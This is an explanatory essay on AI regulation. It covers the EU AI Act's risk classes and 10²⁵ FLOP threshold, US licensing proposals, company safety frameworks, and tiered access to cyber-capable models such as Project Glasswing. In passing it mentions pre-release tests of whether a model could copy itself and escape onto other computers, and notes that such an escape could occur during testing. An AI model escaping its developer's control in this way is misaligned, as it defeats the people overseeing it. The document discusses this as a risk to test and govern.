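A general-purpose model has no single purpose for Annex III to classify. Article 3 defines it as a model that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems. A scheme based only on use would have handled such models badly. Classifying a model as high-risk because someone could build a ranking tool with it would have made nearly all of them high-risk. But if a model stayed minimal-risk until someone built a listed product with it, the firms building on it would have had to vouch for training data they had never seen.

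The Act therefore has separate rules for models, in two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties.

The higher tier is for models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk that comes specifically from "high-impact capabilities". Article 3 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard changes as the most advanced models improve, and it would be hard to apply without a long argument about each new model. Article 51 therefore adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

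A common rule of thumb shows roughly where this line falls. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word in the training data). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens the same model would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would cross it.

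Unless the Commission raises the threshold as AI advances, the top tier will fill with models that are no longer among the most advanced. The Act partly corrects for this by letting a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This could cover a model like o1-mini, which was more capable than its training computation suggested.

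Providers in the top tier must evaluate their models using standardised protocols, assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The flaw-finder would very probably be in this tier. Its developer would have to assess how attackers could use it and reduce the risk of such use, for example through managed access. The developer would not need an official's approval to release the model.

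### Duties, checks and the question of licensing

High-risk systems generally have to meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, whether they are regulated products or listed uses. For the ranking tool, the provider must run a risk-management process, use training data that sufficiently represents the applicants, and look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find these biases, under strict conditions. The tool must keep logs, come with instructions, allow human oversight, and be accurate, robust and secure.

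These requirements leave the provider much discretion. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but it gives no figures. Tutt proposed a fixed limit on how far a hiring tool could under-represent protected groups, whereas Article 9 lets the provider choose its own limit, as long as it is appropriate to the tool's purpose.

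| Class | Main duties | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | Do not sell or use the system | Nobody, though police need authorisation for each live face search |
| High risk: regulated product | Articles 9 to 15, plus the law on that product | Often an outside body |
| High risk: Annex III use | Articles 9 to 15, plus registration | The provider, except for some biometric systems |
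| Transparency duties | Inform people and mark artificial content | Nobody |
| General-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Nobody |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | In addition: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Nobody |
| All other systems | Support staff's understanding of AI | Nobody |

The Bundesnetzagentur summarises the high-risk class as "Only allowed with conformity assessment". This requirement is not a licence, because the ranking tool's provider carries out the assessment itself. It checks its quality-management system and documentation against the Act, declares that the tool complies and puts it on sale without needing anyone's approval. The same procedure applies in every Annex III area except biometrics, and even there a provider may assess itself if it fully applies the official technical standards.

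Product law requires an outside assessment for some regulated products. The manufacturer then needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to test and certify products. This approval works as a licence, even though the notified body may be a private company. But some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows the official standards. The 2026 amendment confirmed that a manufacturer keeps this option when it adds a high-risk AI component, provided it also follows standards covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

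A provider must repeat the conformity assessment if it makes a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If the provider described an update in advance, it can release that update without a new assessment. This partly solves the problem that changing software poses for drug-style approval, but it depends on the provider foreseeing how its system will develop.

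Most official control comes after sale. National authorities can demand documents and have a product withdrawn or recalled, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The employer must use the ranking tool correctly, assign someone to oversee it and, where it controls the input data, ensure their quality. A rejected applicant can complain to an authority and obtain an explanation of a decision based on the tool. Most of this protection for applicants will not apply until December 2027.

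### Free movement and its limits

A provider that meets these requirements gets access to the whole EU market. It puts a CE marking on the system to show that it complies, as manufacturers already do with toys and medical devices. Under Recital 1 of the Act, AI-based goods and services can move freely across borders, and member states cannot restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. The ranking tool's provider can therefore assess it once and sell it in all 27 member states, without needing a second AI approval from a national ministry.

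This works somewhat like a protection from restriction for users, but its purpose is trade and it has large exceptions. Member states may keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, so a government could restrict how employers use a tool that complies with the Act. They may also pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification. Recital 9 preserves national laws with other legitimate aims, such as protecting minors, as long as those laws are not specific to AI. A general limit on screen time in primary schools could therefore keep the reading tutor out of classrooms without breaching the Act.

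Free movement doesn't oblige anyone to supply a system. A company may launch its product everywhere except the EU, or sell it in Germany and refuse customers in Malta, without breaching the Act's rules on risk classes. The access that the Act does require is mostly for firms and authorities. Small companies get priority in any EU-level "sandbox", a supervised environment for testing new systems, and authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documents they need for their work.

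## Proposals to license powerful AI, 2023 to 2024

While EU negotiators were still working on the AI Act, some American politicians and companies began to support a stricter rule for the most powerful models, which would require a licence to build or release one. The idea came to wide attention on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended it to a US Senate subcommittee. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months before.

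### The Senate hearing

Several senators regretted how little Congress had done about social media. In the U.S. Senate transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Dick Durbin recalls that the government once gave online platforms breathing space and says he does not want to repeat the mistake. Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked Altman whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman said yes, and agreed that an agency should be able to revoke it.

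When John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific rules, Altman proposed three. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". It would set tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results. He told another senator, Mazie Hirono, that he wanted the licence for much more powerful future systems and that the models of 2023 did not need it.

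Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, wanted a review like the FDA's before a company offers a product to 100 million people. The developer would have to argue that the benefits outweigh the harms, and an agency could recall the product later. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses, as in the EU, though she conceded to Senator Graham that some tools might need a licence. Senator Hirono doubted that rules on use would be enough, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

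The law firm Pillsbury lists Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. Altman said he wanted the benefits of AI to reach as many people as possible, but none of his three rules would have required anyone to supply AI.

### What would trigger a licence

When Jon Ossoff asked Altman to define which AI systems would need a license, Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest and a capability threshold more accurate. Later proposals used both methods, and some also included high-risk uses.

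*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed rules for general-purpose models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, even if nobody had yet found any. It left narrow models to other rules. Licensing was one option, and another was to have an authority punish companies that broke the safety standards. The paper tentatively suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Shahar Avin's *AI Regulation*, a flow chart for licensing advanced models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, quotes the paper at length in a critique, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023).

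In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the two senior senators on the subcommittee, published a one-page framework. Its licensing rules, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), cover companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. The flaw-finder would need a licence as a general-purpose model, and the ranking tool might need one as a model for high-risk situations. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the framework, as did the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*.

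In their letter *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the youth movement Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked Congress to create a licence with several tiers and the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. They did not define the tiers.

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale base their proposal on how AI is used. In an article that the law blog barnoldlaw excerpted in *Regulating AI* (2023), they argue that high-risk AI should be unlawful until its provider has justified it. They would begin with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, and suggest that duties might start once a system has, or affects, over a million people.

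The most detailed design came in April 2024, when the Center for AI Policy announced *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the bill section by section in *RTFB*, on his blog thezvi. It has four levels of concern:

- **Low:** initially, systems whose final training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP. They face no restrictions.
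- **Medium:** larger systems with a small chance of acquiring a dangerous capability. The developer registers its training plan and tests the system every month. If the system scores 80% on any of certain benchmarks, the developer must stop training and report it.
- **High:** systems with a capability that could pose major security risks, or at or very near the frontier. They need permits.
- **Extremely high:** a class for the new agency to define within a year, with much stricter conditions.

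ControlAI, another campaign group, proposed three licences in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, written after the Seoul AI summit of 2024. A developer would need a training licence to train a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A data centre or cloud provider would need a compute licence if its machines could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. Anyone developing an application with a licensed model would need an application licence.

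These thresholds are far enough apart to treat the same model very differently. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes

6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, the developer would have to register and test the model. The model would be just below the threshold at which ControlAI would require a training licence, and far below the threshold that Anderljung and colleagues suggested.

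ControlAI's compute licence would also cover much smaller operations than its training licence. A data centre at the compute limit of 10¹⁷ operations per second would need 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years at full speed, to train one model at the training threshold of 10²⁵ operations. About a hundred of the leading AI chips of 2023 would reach the compute limit, so a university's computing centre could need a licence even if it couldn't train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

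### What applicants would have to show, and to whom

| Design | What the applicant must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Compliance with safety standards | A supervisory or licensing authority |
| Blumenthal and Hawley | Programmes for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reports | An independent oversight body |
| Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute | That the system is ethical, fair, safe and reliable, with benefits above its risks | A new federal body |
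| Malgieri and Pasquale | Security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability | A licensing agency |
| ControlAI | For training: detailed plans to reduce risk, including shutdown procedures | The national AI safety institute, turned into a regulator |
| Center for AI Policy | A good enough score on the agency's criteria | Three human "AI judges", drawn at random |

Blumenthal and Hawley's conditions mostly concern a company's procedures. A developer with good testing and reporting programmes could meet them even if its model were dangerous, unless the oversight body added a standard for the model itself. Blumenthal and Hawley also use "register" and "license" almost interchangeably, so it is unclear whether a company that filed its papers could go ahead without waiting for approval.

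Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute ask about the system and its benefits, which is a heavier burden. They name the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as a model, but American carmakers certify their own cars, and the agency relies on standards and recalls.

Malgieri and Pasquale defend placing the burden of proof on providers by citing the problems that arise when a regulator acts late. Companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business, and a ban can hurt the people it is meant to protect. After Italy's data-protection authority blocked the chatbots Replika and ChatGPT in 2023, many users suffered emotional distress. Under a licensing system, the regulator would decide before anyone came to depend on the product. But their suggested threshold of a million people partly defeats this purpose, because a provider could gain a million users before it had to meet the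 burden of proof.

The Center for AI Policy's bill would create four permits, for hardware, training, possession of a model's weights (its parameters) and deployment. A deployment permit would cover one final version of a model and a particular set of users, and the company would have to reapply if it substantially changed either. The agency would also score the company's plan for preventing use in places without adequate AI safety laws. The deployment permit would therefore partly decide who may use a model, as well as whether the company may release it. The developer of the flaw-finder might get a permit to supply people who maintain widely used software, and would need another before selling to the public.

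The judges would have 60 days to decide each application, with help from private technical evaluators. A company could appeal to a board and then to the courts. Mowshowitz, who supports much of the bill, thinks it shouldn't give companies these appeals. He argues that criminal courts give defendants extra chances because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake, but in licensing the worse mistake is approving a dangerous model. He also dislikes the scoring, because a developer could spend heavily on a model without knowing what score it needs. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 version of the bill, *Model Legislation*, bases permits on independent private audits.

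### Systems below the line

Most of these designs automatically exempt small enough systems. Altman wanted start-ups, open-source developers and individual researchers to work under a lighter framework, without a licence. In Avin's flow chart, the developer of a low-risk model leaves the scheme and follows whatever other law applies. Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, the publisher of the reading tutor would initially have no obligations to the agency if the tutor ran on a model trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers can check a compute threshold themselves, but an exemption based on expected capabilities, as in Avin's chart, requires someone to predict those capabilities.

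The Center for AI Policy also proposed an exemption for specialised systems that its rules might otherwise cover, such as self-driving cars, navigation, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Their developers could apply using a "fast-track" form of less than two pages and would pay no fee.

The critic Neil Chilson claimed in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the bill would govern everything "from weather forecasting to weapons". Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's director, replied in his *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that it explicitly exempts weather models. Both are partly right, because a small weather model would be exempt automatically, but the developer of a large one would have to file a form. That form amounts to a short licence application if the developer has to wait for an answer.

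Mowshowitz objects that the list exempts systems by purpose. An image generator can do harm whatever its maker says it is for, so he would exempt systems based on their capabilities. That would fit the rest of the bill better, but it would make the form harder to keep to two pages, because the developer would need evidence of what its system cannot do.

ControlAI's proposal would automatically license an application that did not significantly increase the capabilities of the licensed model it was built on. The reading tutor would therefore need no licence if its publisher built it on a small model, but would need an application licence, granted automatically, if the publisher built the same tutor on a frontier model. The proposal does not specify who would judge that the tutor adds no significant capability. Its bans, including one on AI systems that improve other AI systems, would apply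 even to systems below every threshold.

The other proposals do less to exempt harmless systems. Malgieri and Pasquale would exempt smaller providers only at first, because they want the requirements to extend gradually to other applications. Blumenthal and Hawley describe no exemption procedure, and some of their rules would apply with or without a licence. Users would have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system. Congress would also impose "strict limits" on generative AI involving children, so the tutor could face some of the framework's strictest rules even if it didn't need a licence.

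An early version of SB 1047, California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, let the developer of a large model determine for itself that the model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". Amendments in a State Assembly committee removed the exemption and added third-party audits from 2028. Letting developers decide saves the state an application process, but a developer benefits from finding its own model exempt, as does a provider using the EU's exceptions to Annex III.

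An exempt developer could still keep its system to itself. Only Avin links licensing to wider access later. He would let the developer of a high-risk model keep it exclusively for some years, as a drug company does under a patent. Auditors would then check the model at regular intervals. If they no longer found it dangerous, the developer or someone else would release it as open source. Otherwise, a national body or international consortium would take it over.

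### Whether licences protect the largest companies

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, made the best-known case against Altman's proposal in *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024). The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. In Wheeler's experience, these licences kept competitors out and enriched their holders, who then used their political power to weaken the public duties attached to the licences.

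This comparison is limited because the FCC has to turn some applicants away, since two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, while an AI agency could license every company that met its standard. Wheeler himself notes that AI algorithms are not scarce like the airwaves. The fixed cost of applying and Rogers's results for medical devices support his worry more strongly.

Supporters reply that only companies that can already afford a licence would need one. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reported that Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few firms able to train such models. This protects a start-up only while it stays small. A start-up that tried to catch up with OpenAI would have to apply, and under the Center for AI Policy's bill its "resources, abilities, reputation" would affect its score, so a company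 with no record would be at a disadvantage just as it became a serious competitor.

Some proposals also include rules to keep companies from capturing the regulator. Blumenthal and Hawley call for strong conflict-of-interest rules. The Center for AI Policy would exclude people who had worked at a frontier company in the previous three years from senior posts. It would also ban senior officials from holding AI shares, and from lobbying for three years after they leave. These rules address officials' personal interests but not an agency's dependence on money from the industry. Malgieri and Pasquale welcome licence fees as a way to pay for regulators, while Chilson warns that an agency funded by fees and fines has a reason to impose more of them.

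Wheeler's second objection is that licensing is impractical. Anyone can download an open model and change it, so he expects "pirate AI", like the illegal radio station the FCC once found in a Brooklyn attic. Advocates of licensing can answer that they are not targeting small open models, but this works only while open models stay well below the licensing threshold.

Wheeler would keep two parts of Altman's plan, the standards and the agency, and apply them to everyone who provides AI. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC criteria because its electronics gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC limited the signal and left the toy's design to its maker. His plan would remove the privilege that comes with a licence, but it would add duties for harmless products. The publisher of the reading tutor, whom most licensing schemes would leave alone, would have to meet his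 standards.

### Whether licences concentrate power

Howard was more worried about who would control the licensed models. He argued that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be misused, so a developer could satisfy a safety regulator only by keeping the full model private and offering the public a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company would still have the full model and could use it to build better ones. If AI became extremely powerful, everyone who wanted power would try to join such a company, steal its model or train their own, which Howard estimated cost about $100 million. Ordinary people and honest researchers would have only the restricted service.

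If AI never becomes that powerful, he thinks licensing would be unnecessary and might let companies capture the regulator, but society could live with it. He therefore focuses on the future that worries supporters of licensing, in which AI does become that powerful. He would regulate high-risk uses, make operators disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect that infrastructure directly. For example, he would secure benchtop DNA printers if criminals could use them to make a pathogen. He would also encourage open models, so that many independent experts could look for threats.

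Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous capabilities can be hard to predict without intensive testing, and that rules for particular sectors would probably miss some severe risks. Howard answers that a model does nothing until someone uses it, so developing one cannot be harmful. This is the weakest step in his argument. He expects thieves to copy the models, which is a reason to regulate how developers guard them before release. Altman also proposed testing whether a model can escape on its own, and an escape could happen while the developer was still testing the model.

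Howard's argument about access is stronger. The licensing designs may reduce public access and give the public little in return, and open weights would have almost no chance under the strictest of them. Chilson claims that the Center for AI Policy's bill would make open-source projects verify and track all their users. Green-Lowe calls this false and replies that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators must apply the rules fairly. But a project that pays no fee may still fail the criteria for deployment. Mowshowitz notes that these include tracing how people use a model, keeping it out of certain countries and being able to shut it down, none of which a developer can do after publishing the weights. He supports strict rules and accepts that a high-concern model could not have open weights.

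Licensing would strengthen a concentration of power that already existed. No law required OpenAI to offer GPT-4 only through an interface in 2023, and Howard himself describes how Google's data, chips and products reinforce each other. Without licensing, companies could publish their models, but they could also keep them private or refuse customers.

### The trouble with defining the class

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework that a government would have to define the key terms before it could license AI developers. Altman's suggestions at the hearing show how hard that is. One was a threshold for models that can influence a person's behaviour or beliefs, but almost any chatbot can do that, and some useful ones, such as reading tutors, are meant to. The other, for models that could help create new biological agents, is much narrower,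 but finding out whether a model meets it requires difficult tests.

The New York Legislature's *A. 3356*, a bill from the 2025–2026 session, would have a director decide which high-risk advanced systems must register. The class includes systems designed to cause material harm to people, wildlife or the environment "on purpose or without purpose". It is hard to see how a developer could design a system to cause harm without purpose, or tell in advance that its system was outside this class.

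The usual reply is to start with a rough threshold and let an agency adjust it. The Center for AI Policy's bill requires a yearly review of the high-concern thresholds, but they are easier to tighten than to loosen. Chilson calls this a one-way ratchet, and Mowshowitz notes that the review covers only whether the thresholds are strict enough. Over time the licensed class could fill with ordinary models, much like the EU's top tier for general-purpose models.

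### What legislators chose instead

None of these licensing designs became law. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year, but Congress did not enact one. The Center for AI Policy's bill had no sponsor in Congress when Chilson attacked it, and by mid-2025 the Center was calling its revised version ambitious compared with what Congress was discussing. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), a bipartisan draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, also addresses catastrophic risks.

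State legislators chose to require disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require. *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a briefing for British politicians, explains that under the laws it covers, companies write their own protocols and carry out their own evaluations, and that the American laws require no independent audit. The states therefore left out two of Altman's three proposals, licensing and outside audits.

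The laws kept the idea of a threshold that exempts small developers. They set it by cost or computing power, so developers of less advanced models are exempt without having to apply. Deciding where to set the threshold is still difficult. According to the California Department of Technology's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, SB 53 directs the department to consider simpler ways to determine who is covered, and ways for people outside the company to verify it. Being covered matters less than it would under a licensing system, because if the flaw-finder's developer falls under SB 53, it must publish a safety framework but may release the model without anyone's approval.

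## Access that depends on what a model can do, 2022 to 2026

While legislators debated licences, developers were already deciding for themselves which models to release and to whom. In 2022 the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane called one method "structured access". The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it only remotely, so it can block some uses and allow others. A year later the researcher Irene Solaiman described a range of release options, from keeping the model entirely inside the company to publishing everything. Between these are, in order, staged release, use through a website, use through a programming interface and downloadable weights. Each step gives outsiders more freedom to study and adapt the model but reduces the developer's control.

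Developers still needed a way to choose among these options for each model. From 2023, the leading companies began to base this choice on capability tests.

### From test results to release conditions

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a safety framework. This is a company policy that names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and lists what the company will do once a model reaches one.

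OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, sets two capability levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented routes to it. Under the framework, a model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

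OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

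In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and set up monitoring of the model's actions. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. Two days later OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was broadly available, with stronger protections. OpenAI can therefore release a model to the public even at its top risk level. In 2025 the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the company had yet to specify its responses to Critical capabilities, which left it free to decide on them once a model reached that level.

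Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels". A model reaches the cybersecurity level if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". The company sets alert thresholds below each level because a model may improve between tests. If a model reaches a level, staff develop safeguards, try to defeat them, and write a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe enough. An internal body must accept the remaining risk before anyone outside the company gets the model.

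That body may consider how many people will have access. Google DeepMind can therefore give a few trusted testers a model that it would not release publicly. The body may also consider whether a rival already offers similar capabilities with weaker safeguards, since one more such model would then add little risk. This is reasonable for each company alone, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others.

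The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises to screen requests and answers with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, and to exempt trusted users from this screening. Anthropic had sketched such exemptions in October 2024, when it planned to check whether each partner was trustworthy and its intended use beneficial.

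Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard even if other companies don't.

These frameworks work like a licensing system in which the applicant also decides whether to grant the licence. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports Anthropic now publishes but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, finds that the company relies on its own judgement, with limited external accountability. People outside a company cannot easily check whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", though they can check a model against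 a compute threshold if they know how much computation was used to train it.

### Differential access

Safety frameworks mainly address how much harm a model could do. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also considers who could use the same capability for protection. If a developer withholds a flaw-finding model from everyone, attackers may still use a slightly less capable open model, steal the original, or build their own with a government's backing. The institute calls the defenders' resulting disadvantage an "offensive overhang". It proposes "differential access", which means shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more than attackers.

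The institute describes three approaches, which become stricter as capabilities become more dangerous.

| Approach | Suitable capabilities | What the developer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk, such as those of widely available open models | Opens the model to everyone, or brings it to chosen defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk | Checks users and gives each tier different capabilities | Complex to run, and may favour rich organisations |
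| Deny by Default | The most dangerous, such as giving unskilled hackers the abilities of a nation-state | Admits a select few after strict vetting, and monitors them continually | Less innovation, and weaker defenders stay exposed |

"Promote" can mean just publishing a model, but the institute also wants developers to offer early access and financial incentives, and to work with governments and service providers to get defenders using it. This goes well beyond the EU's residual risk class, which leaves systems largely unregulated. Under Promote Access, somebody would have the job of finding the schools or water companies that could use a tool and helping them adopt it. But it doesn't give anyone a right to access, because the developer chooses whom to help.

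At the other extreme, Deny by Default still gives defenders some access, because the institute holds that developers should give them an advantage even in the most restrictive case. It acknowledges that a developer could admit no defenders, or only governments, but recommends looking for a safer way to share the benefits. In one of its four sample schemes, a government or other operator keeps a very capable model to itself and runs simulated attacks on other organisations' systems. A power company, for example, could learn where its defences fail without having access to the model.

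The developer would choose an approach in six steps, starting with an assessment of the flaw-finder's capabilities. It could use the UK AI Security Institute's scale, which runs from 0 for no skill to 6 for the skill of a well-resourced nation-state. The highest score in any area counts, so if the flaw-finder scores 5 at breaking into systems and 2 at staying hidden afterwards, the developer should treat it as a 5. The developer should also allow for how much others could cheaply raise the model's abilities with extra training or software.

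Next the developer sets a goal. "Reducing flaws in open-source software" is too broad to identify the right users, but "reducing flaws in code that is already in use" suggests security researchers and organisations that scan code on a large scale. In the third step the developer assesses possible defenders and selects some, and in the fourth it chooses one of the three approaches. The last two steps cover the organisation's policies, such as support for new users, and technical controls, such as identity checks and logging.

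The institute rates defenders on two qualities. Maturity is how securely an organisation operates and how readily it can adopt new tools. Criticality is how much others depend on it. Three classes come out as priorities:

- **Keystone Defenders** score high on both. They include makers of operating systems, large cloud companies and government cybersecurity agencies.
- **Low-Maturity Critical Actors** are organisations that society depends on but that lack staff or expertise, such as many operators of energy and water systems.
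- **Force Multipliers** are mature but less critical themselves. Security researchers are the main example, because the flaws they find are often in software that many people use.

The first two classes come before the third. In a sample scheme for managed access, Keystone Defenders get the full model with minimal safeguards. Researchers and smaller security firms can use the model to prove that a flaw is exploitable, but not to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets a version that blocks work useful to both attackers and defenders.

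The institute strongly recommends giving advanced capabilities only to organisations that meet minimum standards of security and capacity to adopt them. A badly staffed water company could therefore be near the top of the priority list and still fail to meet those standards. The institute partly addresses this by favouring suppliers whose work protects many customers, so that the water company benefits without running the model itself.

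### Project Glasswing

Less than a year later, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. It closely resembled another of the sample schemes, in which a developer gives a small group of Keystone Defenders a head start. The project gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), who worked on the 2025 report, point out in *Beyond Glasswing* that three of the report's examples became partners: Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation.

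The partners used the model mainly to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

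Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094, or 62.4%, deserved one of the top two grades. If the unchecked flaws are similar, the total would be

6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,900.

Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Many reports were only a few weeks old, and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up.

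Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on computer security, objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws have been patched and that Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge its figures. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. That claim is hard to reconcile with results from outside Anthropic, such as the UK's AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. His complaint about the missing details is stronger. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but outsiders cannot check its counts until it publishes the flaws.

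The number of flaws found is also a poor measure of how much safer anyone is. A better measure would be the share that maintainers fixed before an attacker found them, and the nearest available figure is 14%. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the less capable but generally available Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That total may include minor flaws, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the companies were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for an overworked volunteer, which suggests that having staff to make repairs can matter as much as access to the best model.

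In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a group from more than 15 countries, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

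### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI let many more people apply. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It later added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cybersecurity, and users in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security tasks. The goal was to enrol thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*. This enrolment target can't be compared with Anthropic's counts of flaws found and patched, because they measure different things.

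| | Project Glasswing, by June 2026 | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Who could get in | About 200 organisations that Anthropic selected | Individuals and organisations that applied and passed OpenAI's checks |
| What they received | Mythos Preview | Fewer refusals, and a specialised cyber model for the highest tiers |
| What others could use | Anthropic's less capable public models | OpenAI's ordinary models with standard safeguards |

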